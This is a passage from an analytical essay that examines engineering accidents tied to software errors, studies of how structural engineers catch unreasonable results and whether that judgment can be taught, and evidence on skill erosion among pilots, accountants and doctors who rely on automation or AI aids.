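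| San Onofre | Flow speeds too low for the vibration analysis | Two meanings of velocity: both parts of Mitsubishi | Nobody made the required comparison |
| Panama | Treatment times about twice as long as needed | Long treatments and sick patients: machine operators, oncologists, physicists | Automation complacency and a heavy workload |

Lack of skill is the weakest explanation for why these errors went unnoticed. The calculations that would have exposed the errors at Hartford, San Onofre and Panama were fairly simple, and people in those professions could do them. Inexperience played some part in the Columbia analysis, but the engineers knew the limits of their knowledge. As with Sleipner A, though, skill in a profession as a whole doesn't prove that each person involved was competent.

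The checks that people did make are more informative than the independent check that was missing in all four cases. An accident happens only when an error has escaped every check, so investigators can nearly always name another one that would have caught it. At Hartford, the inspectors measured the sag and sent the result to the designers. In Panama, the oncologists noticed the symptoms and asked the physicists about them. Both times, the warning went to the people who had done the original calculation, and they judged it using the same assumptions.

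A checker also needs both the authority to demand an answer and a method that could reveal the error. The citizen who complained about the Hartford roof could not order a new analysis, and the shuttle engineers could not order photographs. Panama's oncologists had enough authority to get a review, but the review failed because it left out the one number that was wrong.

### Had engineers lost touch with physical things?

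The historian Eugene Ferguson offered a broader explanation in *How Engineers Lose Touch*, published in Invention & Technology. Until the 1960s, he says, American engineering students learned to draw, worked in foundries and machine shops, and visited factories, which gave them a feel for how materials and machines behave. By the 1980s, universities had replaced much of this with mathematical analysis, and graduates were less able to tell when a result was physically absurd. Ferguson thinks that nearly all engineering failures come from faulty judgment rather than faulty calculation. He cites Hartford as one example, which he takes from the engineer Henry Petroski.

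Some of Ferguson's evidence is persuasive. In 1986 General Electric began selling refrigerators with a new type of compressor. A technician with thirty years' experience had tested the compressors and seen discoloured metal, worn surfaces and a black, oily crust. Managers ignored him because no compressor had failed during the shortened tests. The company later replaced more than a million compressors at a cost of about $450 million. The technician had the kind of knowledge Ferguson values but lacked the standing to make anybody listen, so the case is also about authority.

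Of the four investigated cases, Hartford fits Ferguson's argument best. Somebody who pictured the outer bars in three dimensions might have seen that they could bow sideways, and people who looked at the roof itself were more worried than those who had modelled it. But the timing fits less well. The designers began work on the roof in 1970, so the senior ones had presumably studied before the universities changed their courses. If so, they either lost their feel for structures at work or still had it and did not use it.

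The Columbia accident fits Ferguson's argument poorly, because the calculations were a better warning than the judgment used to overrule them. The engineers who studied the launch film were among the most worried, as Ferguson might expect. But managers were confident largely because foam had hit shuttles before and the shuttles had landed safely. Practical experience can mislead people when an event lies far outside it.

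His argument explains even less at San Onofre and in Panama. Knowing how tubes vibrate would help a designer understand why the velocity matters, but not identify which velocity a program has printed. The Panamanian physicists worked closely with their equipment. They calibrated the radiation beam regularly, and the IAEA found those checks satisfactory. But the staff checked the machine, whose output they could measure, much more carefully than the program that calculated how long to run it.

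Ferguson wants engineers to have a better feel for materials, but he also endorses a proposal by the British engineer Alfred Pugsley to give the chief engineer of any pioneering project a "sparring partner", a senior colleague whose objections the chief could not ignore. The designers of the Hartford roof needed such a colleague, regardless of what they had learned at university.

### What accident reports leave out

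Accident investigators see the errors that engineers failed to catch. Suppose engineers make 1,000 serious modelling errors and catch 990 of them before anyone is hurt, a detection rate of 99%. If the other ten cause accidents, all ten reports will describe failed checks, and a reader might wrongly conclude that checking hardly ever works. The same ten reports would exist if engineers had made only 20 errors and caught half of them.

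Ferguson's method is especially vulnerable to selection bias. He describes keeping a file of newspaper stories about failures and expecting it to grow. It probably would have grown whether engineers were getting better or worse, because newspapers seldom report on structures that haven't failed. The four cases here have a similar bias, since people remember them partly because software was involved.

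Investigators also rarely know how many analyses people ran without trouble. Panama is a partial exception. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* reports that the hospital treated 478 patients for pelvic cancers between August 2000 and March 2001, so the 28 who received the wrong treatment times were about 6% of them. However, the hospital had used the program to calculate times for only 56 patients with partly blocked beams, and just 11 of those received acceptable treatment. The error rate therefore depends heavily on which group one counts. To calculate a rate for Hartford, we would need to know how many large roofs engineers had designed with similar software and how many had serious faults.

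Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Real structures often differ a little from predictions, and engineers can't stop work over every difference. Knowing how many roofs have sagged twice as much as predicted and stayed up would help us judge how strong the warning at Hartford was. Earlier shuttles had landed safely after being damaged by foam strikes, and each safe landing made the next strike look less dangerous.

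Records made before the outcome provide some protection against hindsight. The shuttle engineers asked for photographs while Columbia was still in orbit, and Panama's oncologists asked for a review months before anyone knew about the overdoses. The newspaper report that Hartford's ironworkers had vowed never to enter the finished building is weaker evidence, because it appeared four months after the collapse. San Onofre is most open to the charge of hindsight, since the mismatch looks obvious only when somebody compares the two definitions of velocity.

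Engineers also made fatal mistakes long before they had computers. In 1907 a railway bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed and killed at least 74 workers. Its designers had applied rules for ordinary steel columns to much larger ones, and according to Brady they refused to believe their methods were wrong even when the half-built bridge showed clear signs of distress. The Hartford failure was very similar, except that it involved software. Wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in 1940, although published records described similar failures in the nineteenth century.

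Software may also have prevented some disasters. A large radio telescope in West Virginia, built in 1962, collapsed in 1988 when one overstressed steel plate broke. An expert panel said computer analysis, which the designers did not have, would identify such weak points in a modern telescope. Ferguson mocks this confidence but gives no reason to think the panel was wrong about that plate. Accident reports cannot show whether software has made engineers worse at catching mistakes, because researchers cannot use them to count how many mistakes engineers made and how many they caught before and after adopting it.

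## How well do engineers spot wrong results, and can it be taught?

James Hanson, a professor at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, sought more direct evidence than accident reports can give by asking structural engineers how they had discovered errors. He taught their methods to students and tested both groups on recognising unreasonable results. The engineers did much better than students who had taken a conventional course, and ten weeks of Hanson's teaching closed about two fifths of the gap. But an older British test suggests that many students already had a weak grasp of structures before software became routine, so software can't be the only cause.

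### How 35 engineers found errors

Hanson interviewed 35 structural engineers from ten firms across the United States, using a method described in *A Procedure for Gathering Experience from Practicing Engineers* (Hanson and Brophy, 2006). Their experience ranged from a year or less to 55 years, with a median of eight. He asked each engineer to recall the most recent time they had found something unreasonable in the results of an analysis or design, and then the most alarming time. He also asked what errors were common and how they checked for them.

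Hanson's essay for engineering teachers, *Blinded by the Byte*, covers 71 accounts of how somebody discovered an error. In nearly a fifth of them, the error was found only on site, where it costs the most to fix. In two fifths, he writes, the engineers used skills they had been taught. Some of those engineers may have worked the skills out for themselves, though, because Hanson (2006), in *Quick Methods for Finding Errors in Structural Analysis and Design Results*, gives the same proportion, 35 out of 87 accounts and examples, for strategies that *can* be taught.

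*How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2020) sorts the strategies into eight categories. An earlier paper by Hanson and the psychologist Patrick Brophy, *Preliminary Results from Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Results* (2009), used seven of those categories and counted 106 examples.

| Strategy | Example | Count in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
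| Comparison | Add up all the vertical support forces and compare the total with the expected weight of the building | 34 |
| Previous experience | Notice that the beams are much bigger than in a similar building | 25 |
| Field | Discover the problem during or after construction | 14 |
| Rule of thumb | Expect a steel beam to be about 1/24 as deep as its span, or 330 mm for an 8 m beam | 7 |
| Visualization | Imagine cuts through the building and trace the wind load down to the foundation | 5 |
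| Extreme value | Reject a floor beam that sags by several metres | 4 |
| Information check | Probably checks such as whether the connections on the drawings match those in the analysis | No separate count |
| Other | Confirm which building code applies locally | 17 |

Hanson recommends comparison as the core of training, partly because engineers mentioned it most often. It's also easier to teach than previous experience, which takes years of projects to build up. Rules of thumb mainly help engineers choose the size of a beam or column, and people need little training to reject an absurd result. Comparison is well suited to checking software output because the forces have to balance however complicated the model is. An engineer who had compared the shear force with the water load on Sleipner A's tricell wall would have found the error.

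Barner, Brown and Linton make a similar distinction in *Structural Engineering Heuristics in an Engineering Workplace and Academic Environments* (2020). Some quick methods depend on what a person or firm has built before, while others rest on the discipline's basic concepts and carry over more easily to new jobs. Barner and colleagues also note that more precise calculations have shown some traditional rules of thumb to be wrong. When a program's result disagrees with a rule of thumb, engineers therefore have a reason to investigate, but the program is not necessarily at fault.

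In 28 of the 67 accounts that Hanson had classified by 2006, engineers found their own mistakes. In the other 39, one person found another's mistake. Hanson took this as evidence for having someone else check every design, though he also suggested that experienced engineers spend more time reviewing and that people may prefer not to talk about their own mistakes. In his later paper, he argued that designers should share responsibility for quality control with their reviewers.

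None of these counts is a detection rate, because nobody can describe an error they never found. Hanson got a better view of checking from four of the engineers, who each spent about 20 hours on a preliminary design he had set and then went through it with him. They had little difficulty describing their designs, but they either struggled to explain how they had checked them or admitted that they hadn't. Hanson found several errors during the conversations. Nobody was going to build these designs, so the engineers may have checked them less carefully than paid work. Most of the people he interviewed said they typically found an error at least once a day on the job, so the four presumably knew how to look for such errors, even though some of them hadn't done so here.

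### A test of judgment

Hanson's test has six questions and lasts 30 minutes. Each question offers four answers to a structural problem, only one of them reasonable. The candidate has to choose it and explain either why it is reasonable or what is wrong with the others. In one example of the format, the candidate sees a loaded beam and four sketches of its bent shape. One sketch shows the end of the beam moving up or down where a support prevents it. Another has a kink, although the beam is continuous, and a third curves the wrong way. Five minutes per question is too short for a full analysis, so candidates have to rely on quick checks.

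| Group | Number tested | Chose the most reasonable answer | Justified the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2004, conventional course | 34 | 50% | 49% |
| Students, 2005, taught to evaluate results | 48 | 67% | 70% |
| Students, 2006, also taught to monitor their own thinking | 44 | 66% | 69% |
| Students, 2007, same teaching as 2006 | 30 | 69% | 69% |
| Practising engineers | 8 | 92% | 72% |

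The engineers chose the right answer almost twice as often as the conventionally taught students. The gap in knowledge was probably wider, because anyone who guessed blindly would score 25% on average. If we assume that people either knew an answer or guessed at random, the share they knew is (score − 25)/75, which is about a third for the 2004 students and nearly nine tenths for the engineers. This assumption is crude, because a student who could rule out two of the answers would have an even chance of guessing correctly.

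Eight engineers are also too few to represent the profession. Together they got about four of their 48 answers wrong, so one weak engineer could have lowered the average noticeably. Hanson (2006) reports in *Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Structural Analysis Results* that all but one had a master's degree. Experience, further study and the firms' hiring choices could each explain part of their lead over the students.

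The engineers were much better at choosing answers than at explaining their choices. They may simply have written less than students who were working for a grade. But engineers had also often needed prompting in the interviews to describe how they had recognised an error. Hanson and Brophy think much of this reasoning is unconscious. If so, senior engineers may be able to catch a junior's mistakes without being able to teach the junior how to do it.

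### What the teaching changed

In 2005 Hanson began teaching the engineers' methods in a structural analysis course required for all civil engineering students at his institute. In one example, snow has drifted against an air-conditioning unit on a roof, so the load varies along the beam below. Students spread the total load evenly and use wL²/8 for the largest bending moment, which gives a result about 12% too low. They also learn to predict whether the simplification will make the answer too high or too low, so that they can tell an expected difference from a suspicious one.

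In the homework, students first guessed some feature of the answer, then worked out an approximate solution, and then solved the full problem. Finally, they checked that the forces balanced, argued that the result was reasonable, and explained why their guess had been close or far off. Any guess earned full marks, so students had no reason to calculate the answer first and present it as a guess. About two thirds of the way through the course, they began doing the same exercises with a structural analysis program, without studying the method it used.

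From 2006 the course also covered metacognition, the habit of monitoring one's own thinking. To introduce it, the instructor brought a flexible beam to class, described a loading and asked whether the free end would go up or down. He then placed the weights so that the beam did the opposite of what most students had predicted, and they had to work out which of their assumptions were wrong.

After Hanson changed the course, the share of correct choices rose by 16 to 19 percentage points and stayed there for three years, so the improvement can't be explained by one unusually strong class. But he measured only one year of conventional teaching, 2004, and some of the gain might be due to an unusually weak class that year. Students in the new course could also practise on old exam questions of the same type. If the 2004 class had less of this practice, some of the gain came from familiarity with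 the format. Adding metacognition made no visible difference to the scores.

To make room for the new material, Hanson cut only two of the 40 lectures, both on a hand method for complicated structures, and kept every topic. Students' test scores improved by a third after he changed the course, but their confidence hardly changed. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their ability to evaluate results at 3.5 before the change and 3.6 afterwards.

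In *Blinded by the Byte*, Hanson looks back on 14 years of this teaching and reports that it substantially narrowed the gap in both the compulsory course and an elective for students who want to specialise in structures. Students in the compulsory course could justify their choices almost as well as the engineers, and those in the elective could do it better than the engineers. The essay gives no scores. The engineers' 72% is not a very high standard, and students who have practised writing justifications for two courses have an advantage over people who have not.

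*Towards an Improved Teaching of Structural Behaviour* (Caprani, 2010) describes a less successful trial, in which third-year students worked with basic structural models and final-year students learned how structural software works internally. Multiple-choice tests before and after the teaching gave generally inconclusive results, and Caprani found evidence that such questions may not be the best way to measure physical reasoning. The evidence that judgment can be taught therefore comes mainly from one professor's courses at one institute.

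Many American courses still do not teach quick checks of this kind. Solnosky (2026), in *To Teach, To Leverage or To Exclude*, surveyed 16 university teachers and 35 practising engineers. In about 60% of the teachers' responses, they said they did not teach approximate methods for checking whether an analysis is reasonable. The engineers wanted universities to spend more time on intuition about results and on validating software output, though most of them had graduated from Solnosky's own university.

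### Judging a computer's answer

Candidates taking Hanson's test know that three of the four answers are wrong. An engineer at work usually sees one answer and has no particular reason to suspect it. Researchers could better measure how well engineers catch errors in that situation by planting some in their ordinary work, but none of these studies did so.

Hanson and Brophy interviewed students about two problems, one that another engineer had solved by hand and one that another engineer had modelled on a computer, and asked whether the results were reasonable. The students thought aloud while Brophy, who is not an engineer, listened. Among students from the conventional course, 8 of 15 judged the computer result correctly, compared with 10 of 14 from the new course. Only one of those 8 and three of those 10 could identify the source of the error. On the hand solution, the students from the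 new course did worse, with 6 of 14 correct against 10 of 16. Hanson and Brophy call the results inconclusive, which is fair with groups this small.

All 31 students used a calculation or a basic principle, such as the balance of forces, to check the hand solution, but only 12 did so for the computer solution. Nearly all the students checked the computer solution by looking at features of the diagrams, such as the bent shape. The new course did not change this habit, since 7 of the 16 students from the old course and 5 of the 15 from the new one used a calculation or principle to check the computer solution.

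Looking at shapes can reveal some mistakes, such as a support wrongly entered as clamped. But if a program applies only half of an evenly spread load, the beam bends into the same shape, and the student has to check the numbers to notice. Hanson and Brophy did not investigate why the students treated the two problems differently. The students may have trusted the computer's arithmetic, or looked at the diagrams simply because the program displayed them.

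The students in these interviews still knew they were supposed to judge a result. *Student Reliance on Simulations*, a dissertation on engineering students at Utah State University, describes an experiment that concealed its purpose. In 2022 the researcher invited students in statics courses to practise with a simulation of the method of joints, which finds the forces in a truss (a frame of straight bars) by making the forces balance at each joint. Some students received a working simulation and others a faulty one. The researcher told half of each group that the simulation might contain errors.

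Students with the faulty simulation more often changed right answers to wrong ones, while those with the working simulation more often changed wrong answers to right ones. Most of the students reported that the simulation prompted them to review their work and revise their answers. The dissertation concludes that students often have high levels of both automation complacency and automation bias. The changes from right to wrong best fit automation bias, because these students gave up correct answers of their own.

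But the students were using the program to learn the method. A beginner who disagrees with a teaching program is usually wrong, so deferring to it is often sensible, though less excusable for a licensed engineer. The results also do not show how often students noticed the fault, because a student may suspect the program is wrong and still change their answer.

The warnings could in principle help separate students who could not recognise the fault from those who were not looking for it. But only 34 of the 69 students finished the study, an average of eight or nine in each of the four groups, so only a very large effect would be detectable. If students who noticed something odd were more likely to give up, those who remained would look more trusting than the original 69.

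Students also differ in how willing they are to make extra checks. The study *Beyond Gut Feeling* asked chemical and aeronautical engineering students at two American institutions to assess problems based on simulations. In its preliminary results, students with high grades were the most likely to do more calculations or look up real cases. The study also found hints of a link between practical experience and the ability to assess the problems.

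### Poor understanding before routine software

David Brohn, a British engineer, began testing students' understanding of structures in the 1970s. Brohn and Cowan (1977) gave groups of civil engineering students drawings of simple structures and asked them to sketch the bending moment diagrams, which show how strongly each part bends along its length. For a beam on two supports under an even load, the curve starts at zero at one end, peaks in the middle and returns to zero at the other. The students did not need exact values. An engineer who can make such a sketch can compare it with a program's output. Brohn and Cowan concluded that the average student was less able to sketch these diagrams than should be expected.

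In a later article, Brohn describes a 20-item test and a 15-year study that used graduates joining Ove Arup, a large engineering firm, as its control group. May and Johnson (2008), in *The Teaching of Structural Analysis*, report that he had used an identical test for more than 30 years. The results had always been poor, averaging around 25%, and had declined in recent years.

The early results are hard to blame on software. According to May and Johnson, students used to learn many hand methods and often had to start exam questions by choosing a suitable one. Yet many of them could not sketch how a simple frame would bend. A student can follow a hand method without understanding the structure, much as an engineer can run a program without understanding it. A generation later, Hanson's conventionally taught students did little better once we adjust for guessing, though they had to choose an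 answer rather than draw one, which is a different task.

Software could have contributed to the more recent decline, but so could several other changes that May and Johnson describe. More people were going to university, and many arrived with less knowledge of mechanics than earlier students. Courses had also added management, safety and environmental topics, which left less time for structures. May and Johnson do not give Brohn's scores year by year or compare the students who took the test in different decades, so these causes can't be separated.

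Graduates' poor understanding of structures is not obviously due to neglect by teachers. May and Johnson asked 25 academics and 25 practitioners to rate how important various topics were for understanding structures. Both groups gave hand analysis of simple structures 5 out of 5, and a typical degree course spent a quarter of its structural analysis time on it. Even so, in *Structural behaviour revisited*, Brohn (2021) was still criticising graduates' understanding and urging universities to improve it. Graduates can now sit an exam for the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Certificate in Structural Behaviour*, but its 20 questions are multiple-choice, so candidates choose answers instead of drawing them.

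Brohn's scores don't show how graduates' skills changed after university. A graduate who scored poorly in 1977 might have spent the next ten years calculating by hand in an office and learned there what the university had failed to teach. A graduate with the same score in 2008 would have gone to work with software, so the two might have scored very differently if tested again at 35. Neither Brohn nor Hanson studied the same people before and after they came to rely on a tool.

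Hanson's practising engineers took his test in the mid-2000s and had a median of five years' experience, so about half of them had probably used software from their first day at work. They still chose the right answer 92% of the time. This is weak evidence that people can develop good judgment in an office that relies on software, because there were only eight engineers and nobody had tested them when they graduated.

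## Does relying on a tool wear away a skill people already had?

Brohn's and Hanson's tests did not follow the same people over time, but studies of pilots, accountants and doctors have come closer to doing so. Knowledge that people stopped using tended to fade, sometimes within months, while well-practised physical skills mostly lasted. But some of the apparent loss of skill is probably due to people paying less attention, and a later study with a different design did not find the decline reported in the best-known medical case.

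### An operator with nothing to practise on

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explained how automation could undermine the people who supervise it. The paper is mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous process, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the system and take over if it fails. By then something out of the ordinary has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal. Yet an operator who only watches gets less practice than one who runs the plant by hand.

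Operating an industrial plant takes some physical skill. An experienced operator can move the plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching automation run the plant may also overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

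The operator also needs to know how the process behaves. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge thought they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand. Those supervisors could lose their skill, and the people who replaced them might never acquire it.

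Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to step in.

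She supports her argument with a few earlier studies but does not test it. One of her examples even suggests that workers may resist losing their skills. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Engineers who check simulations seldom have to take over within seconds and don't control anything by hand, so Bainbridge's point about physical skill matters less for them than her point about knowledge. Pilots need both physical skill and knowledge, so researchers can study pilots to find out whether the two fade at different rates.

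### What pilots kept and what they lost

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. An autopilot normally moves the controls for them, and a flight director shows which movements to make when they fly by hand. A flight management computer follows the route and displays the aircraft on a map, and another system warns of failures. The researchers removed these aids in different combinations and counted the pilots' serious errors.

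| Task without the automation | Pilots who practised it at least sometimes | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fly by hand with neither autopilot nor flight director | 2 of 16 | On arrival, off course on 1 of 48 assignments and at the wrong altitude on 5 of 48 |
| Navigate with radio beacons and charts | None | 7 of 16 misplaced the point for abandoning the landing, and 6 of 16 then flew the wrong heading |
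| Recognise a faulty altimeter without a warning | 7 of 16 practised puzzling instrument readings in airline training | 12 of 16 strayed from their assigned altitude |

The pilots flew about as well by hand as with the autopilot, at least on arrival and approach, but they had much more trouble navigating. Nearly all could still tune the beacon equipment and fly to a beacon. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Only one pilot completed the whole navigation exercise without an error.

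The altimeter test most closely resembles checking a faulty output. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not compare the reading with the cockpit's other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. Pilots who said they practised puzzling readings in training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and don't teach pilots how to investigate an unfamiliar one.

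These results don't show how well the same pilots would have done before they had automation, so they may always have made such mistakes. The test was also harder than a normal flight, because most of the pilots had never flown to the airport and the copilot was not allowed to offer advice. None of the pilots had kept up beacon navigation, while 11 of the 16 had sometimes switched off the autopilot, so the difference between the skills may partly reflect practice. Practice can't easily explain why flying without the flight director held up so well, though, since only two pilots had practised it.

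In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested the same pilots again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, calculating in their heads and keeping track of the aircraft's position. However, they had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot can still follow what the computer is doing. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, while cognitive skill requires a person to stop and think about the situation.

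A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), seems to contradict the encouraging finding about hand flying. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience.

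The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Casner's team recorded an error only when a pilot crossed a limit, such as 300 feet from the assigned altitude, while the later study scored the size of each pilot's deviations. A pilot can become less precise without crossing the limit. Bainbridge had predicted that the finer points of timing and adjustment would be especially likely to deteriorate. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of automation from that of making fewer landings, but in either case the likely cause is lack of practice.

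### Accountants who had to relearn their work

Accountants are closer to engineers, because they check calculations and have time to think. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm in northern Europe that kept the books for other companies. They conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, most from the firm and the others from the software supplier and a trade association.

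The work concerned fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machines. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, but it may spread it differently in its accounts and on its tax return. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The company might deduct €10,000 a year in its accounts, but a quarter of the remaining value on its tax return, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years it has deducted €23,750 more on its tax return than in its accounts. Somebody has to track this difference for every asset, under tax rules that change frequently.

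From 2008 the firm used a program that did all this and produced reports in the format of the tax form. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an earlier report on the same firm, says the firm had used the program for over a decade, but the later paper's timeline gives seven years. The accountants gradually stopped examining the reports before sending them. When the tax office asked a question, one of them copied and pasted the program's suggested answer. The program could also display the reasoning behind its figures, but they rarely opened that feature. Lack of access therefore doesn't explain why they stopped checking.

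In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountant responsible for keeping the team's knowledge up to date left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because the old program had done it automatically and some of the accountants didn't know it was necessary. The firm had to hire the old program's supplier to trace and correct the errors.

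The team leader told the researchers that "the skills had eroded". This is probably true of the accountants who had done the work by hand before 2008. One of them, who had 15 years at the firm, said she felt unsure how to do the task without the program. But two of her colleagues, who had joined the department around the time the program arrived, knew the ordinary cases and had never mastered the difficult ones, so they had partly failed to acquire the skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues deliberately use the term "skill erosion" for both.

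Knowledge can also go out of date without anybody forgetting it. An accountant who perfectly remembered the tax rules of 2008 would still have made mistakes in 2015 if the law had changed. Engineers have the same problem when a building code changes.

The evidence comes from people's memories, and nobody tested the accountants before, during or after their years with the program. The evidence also doesn't show that they missed a faulty output, since the program apparently worked almost perfectly, but they lost the knowledge they would have needed to notice one. In a later article for a general audience, *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila adds that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard.

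### A fall in detection, and a study that found none

Doctors have worried about deskilling for years without much data. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, systematically reviewed 22 papers on the subject. Six reported interviews, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) and their co-workers measured how often doctors in Poland found adenomas during colonoscopies. Adenomas are growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors look for them with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, and compared those from before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), according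 to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

If we treat every colonoscopy as independent, these counts are consistent with a fall of about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because only 19 doctors took part and a few of them could have moved the average. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several published objections.

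Another objection is that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. In Norway, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients they were monitoring after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came with symptoms. At those rates, about a fifth of all patients would have to shift from the first group to the second to lower the overall rate by six points. A difference in patients could therefore easily explain part of the Polish fall, but it would have to be large to explain all of it.

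The Polish researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If the doctors had begun to hurry, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing the ability to recognise them. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which the critics find hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. Their point is stronger for adenomas per colonoscopy, since a less skilled doctor should miss some in many patients. Advanced growths are rarer, so a modest decline in their detection might not show up in a study of this size.

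A Norwegian trial from June 2026 offers a better comparison. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

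| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse without AI than before they used it. The result does not rule out a smaller loss, and the data for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one performed only 14.

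Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they performed the colonoscopies without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They report one rate for the whole last phase, so doctors could also have started badly and recovered with practice. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on AI, which would fit with their finding no more polyps with it than without it.

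Other evidence is mixed in quality but does not point to a loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss. In a retrospective study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) linked using AI in initial training with better work later. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

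### Did calculators destroy the sense of scale?

Two meta-analyses give some reason to doubt the long-standing complaint that calculators destroy people's sense of whether a number is about the right size. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 classroom studies in 1986, and Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. Margondai and colleagues report that both found calculator use improved students' skills in calculation and problem solving.

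This is far more evidence than exists for any of the professions above, and it counts against the idea that using a tool always damages the skill it replaces. But calculation and problem solving are not quite the same as a sense of scale. A student can press the right keys for a problem and fail to notice that the answer is a thousand times too big. Margondai and colleagues' summary also does not separate tests that students took with a calculator from tests they took without one, and only the tests without a calculator would reveal a lost skill.

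The students were also still at school, where teachers kept setting them mathematics problems, whereas the accountants stopped doing the work and had nobody to set them exercises. The calculator studies therefore suggest that people can build a skill while using a tool if they keep practising, but they provide little evidence about adults who leave the whole task to the tool.

Satellite navigation is a less comforting comparison, because drivers can hand over all of the route-finding. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Dahmani and Bohbot in which habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. Following the same people over time gives better evidence than comparing different people once. However, people whose sense of direction is already failing may use satellite navigation more often, so the decline could be a cause of the habit as well as a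 result.

### Lost skill or lost attention?

Casner's team tried to measure attention directly by asking the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and differences in mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors.

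Casner and colleagues think these pilots' skills faded because they had got out of the habit of following the flight. The same correlation would appear if their skills were intact but they were less attentive on the day of the test. With 16 pilots and one day of testing, the researchers can't distinguish the two explanations. In the altimeter test, though, every pilot noticed the problem and most still failed to deal with it, so inattention can't explain every failure.

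A change in attention is a plausible explanation for the Polish colonoscopy result. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark a spot may search less widely even when it is switched off. If so, detection would fall with no loss of skill, and could recover soon after the doctor stopped using AI. Researchers could test this by recording doctors' eye movements during colonoscopies without AI, before and after the doctors had used it on other patients.

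The accountants are the best evidence that people who rely on a tool can lose skill as well as attention. They had clearly become complacent, but once the program was gone, they tried hard to do the work and still couldn't. The complacency probably came first, because they stopped reading the reports and keeping up with the law while they could still have understood both.

Experiments on automation bias separate the effect of trust from the loss of skill, because they are too short for a skill to decay. Sánchez reviews studies in which doctors read medical images much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. If researchers had tested these doctors only with a faulty AI, they might have mistaken the effect of trust for deskilling.

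Training does not reliably protect people from being misled by a tool's errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians had learned how AI systems work and where they go wrong, yet wrong advice from a model still misled them. The trial included only trained physicians, so it can't show whether training made them less susceptible.

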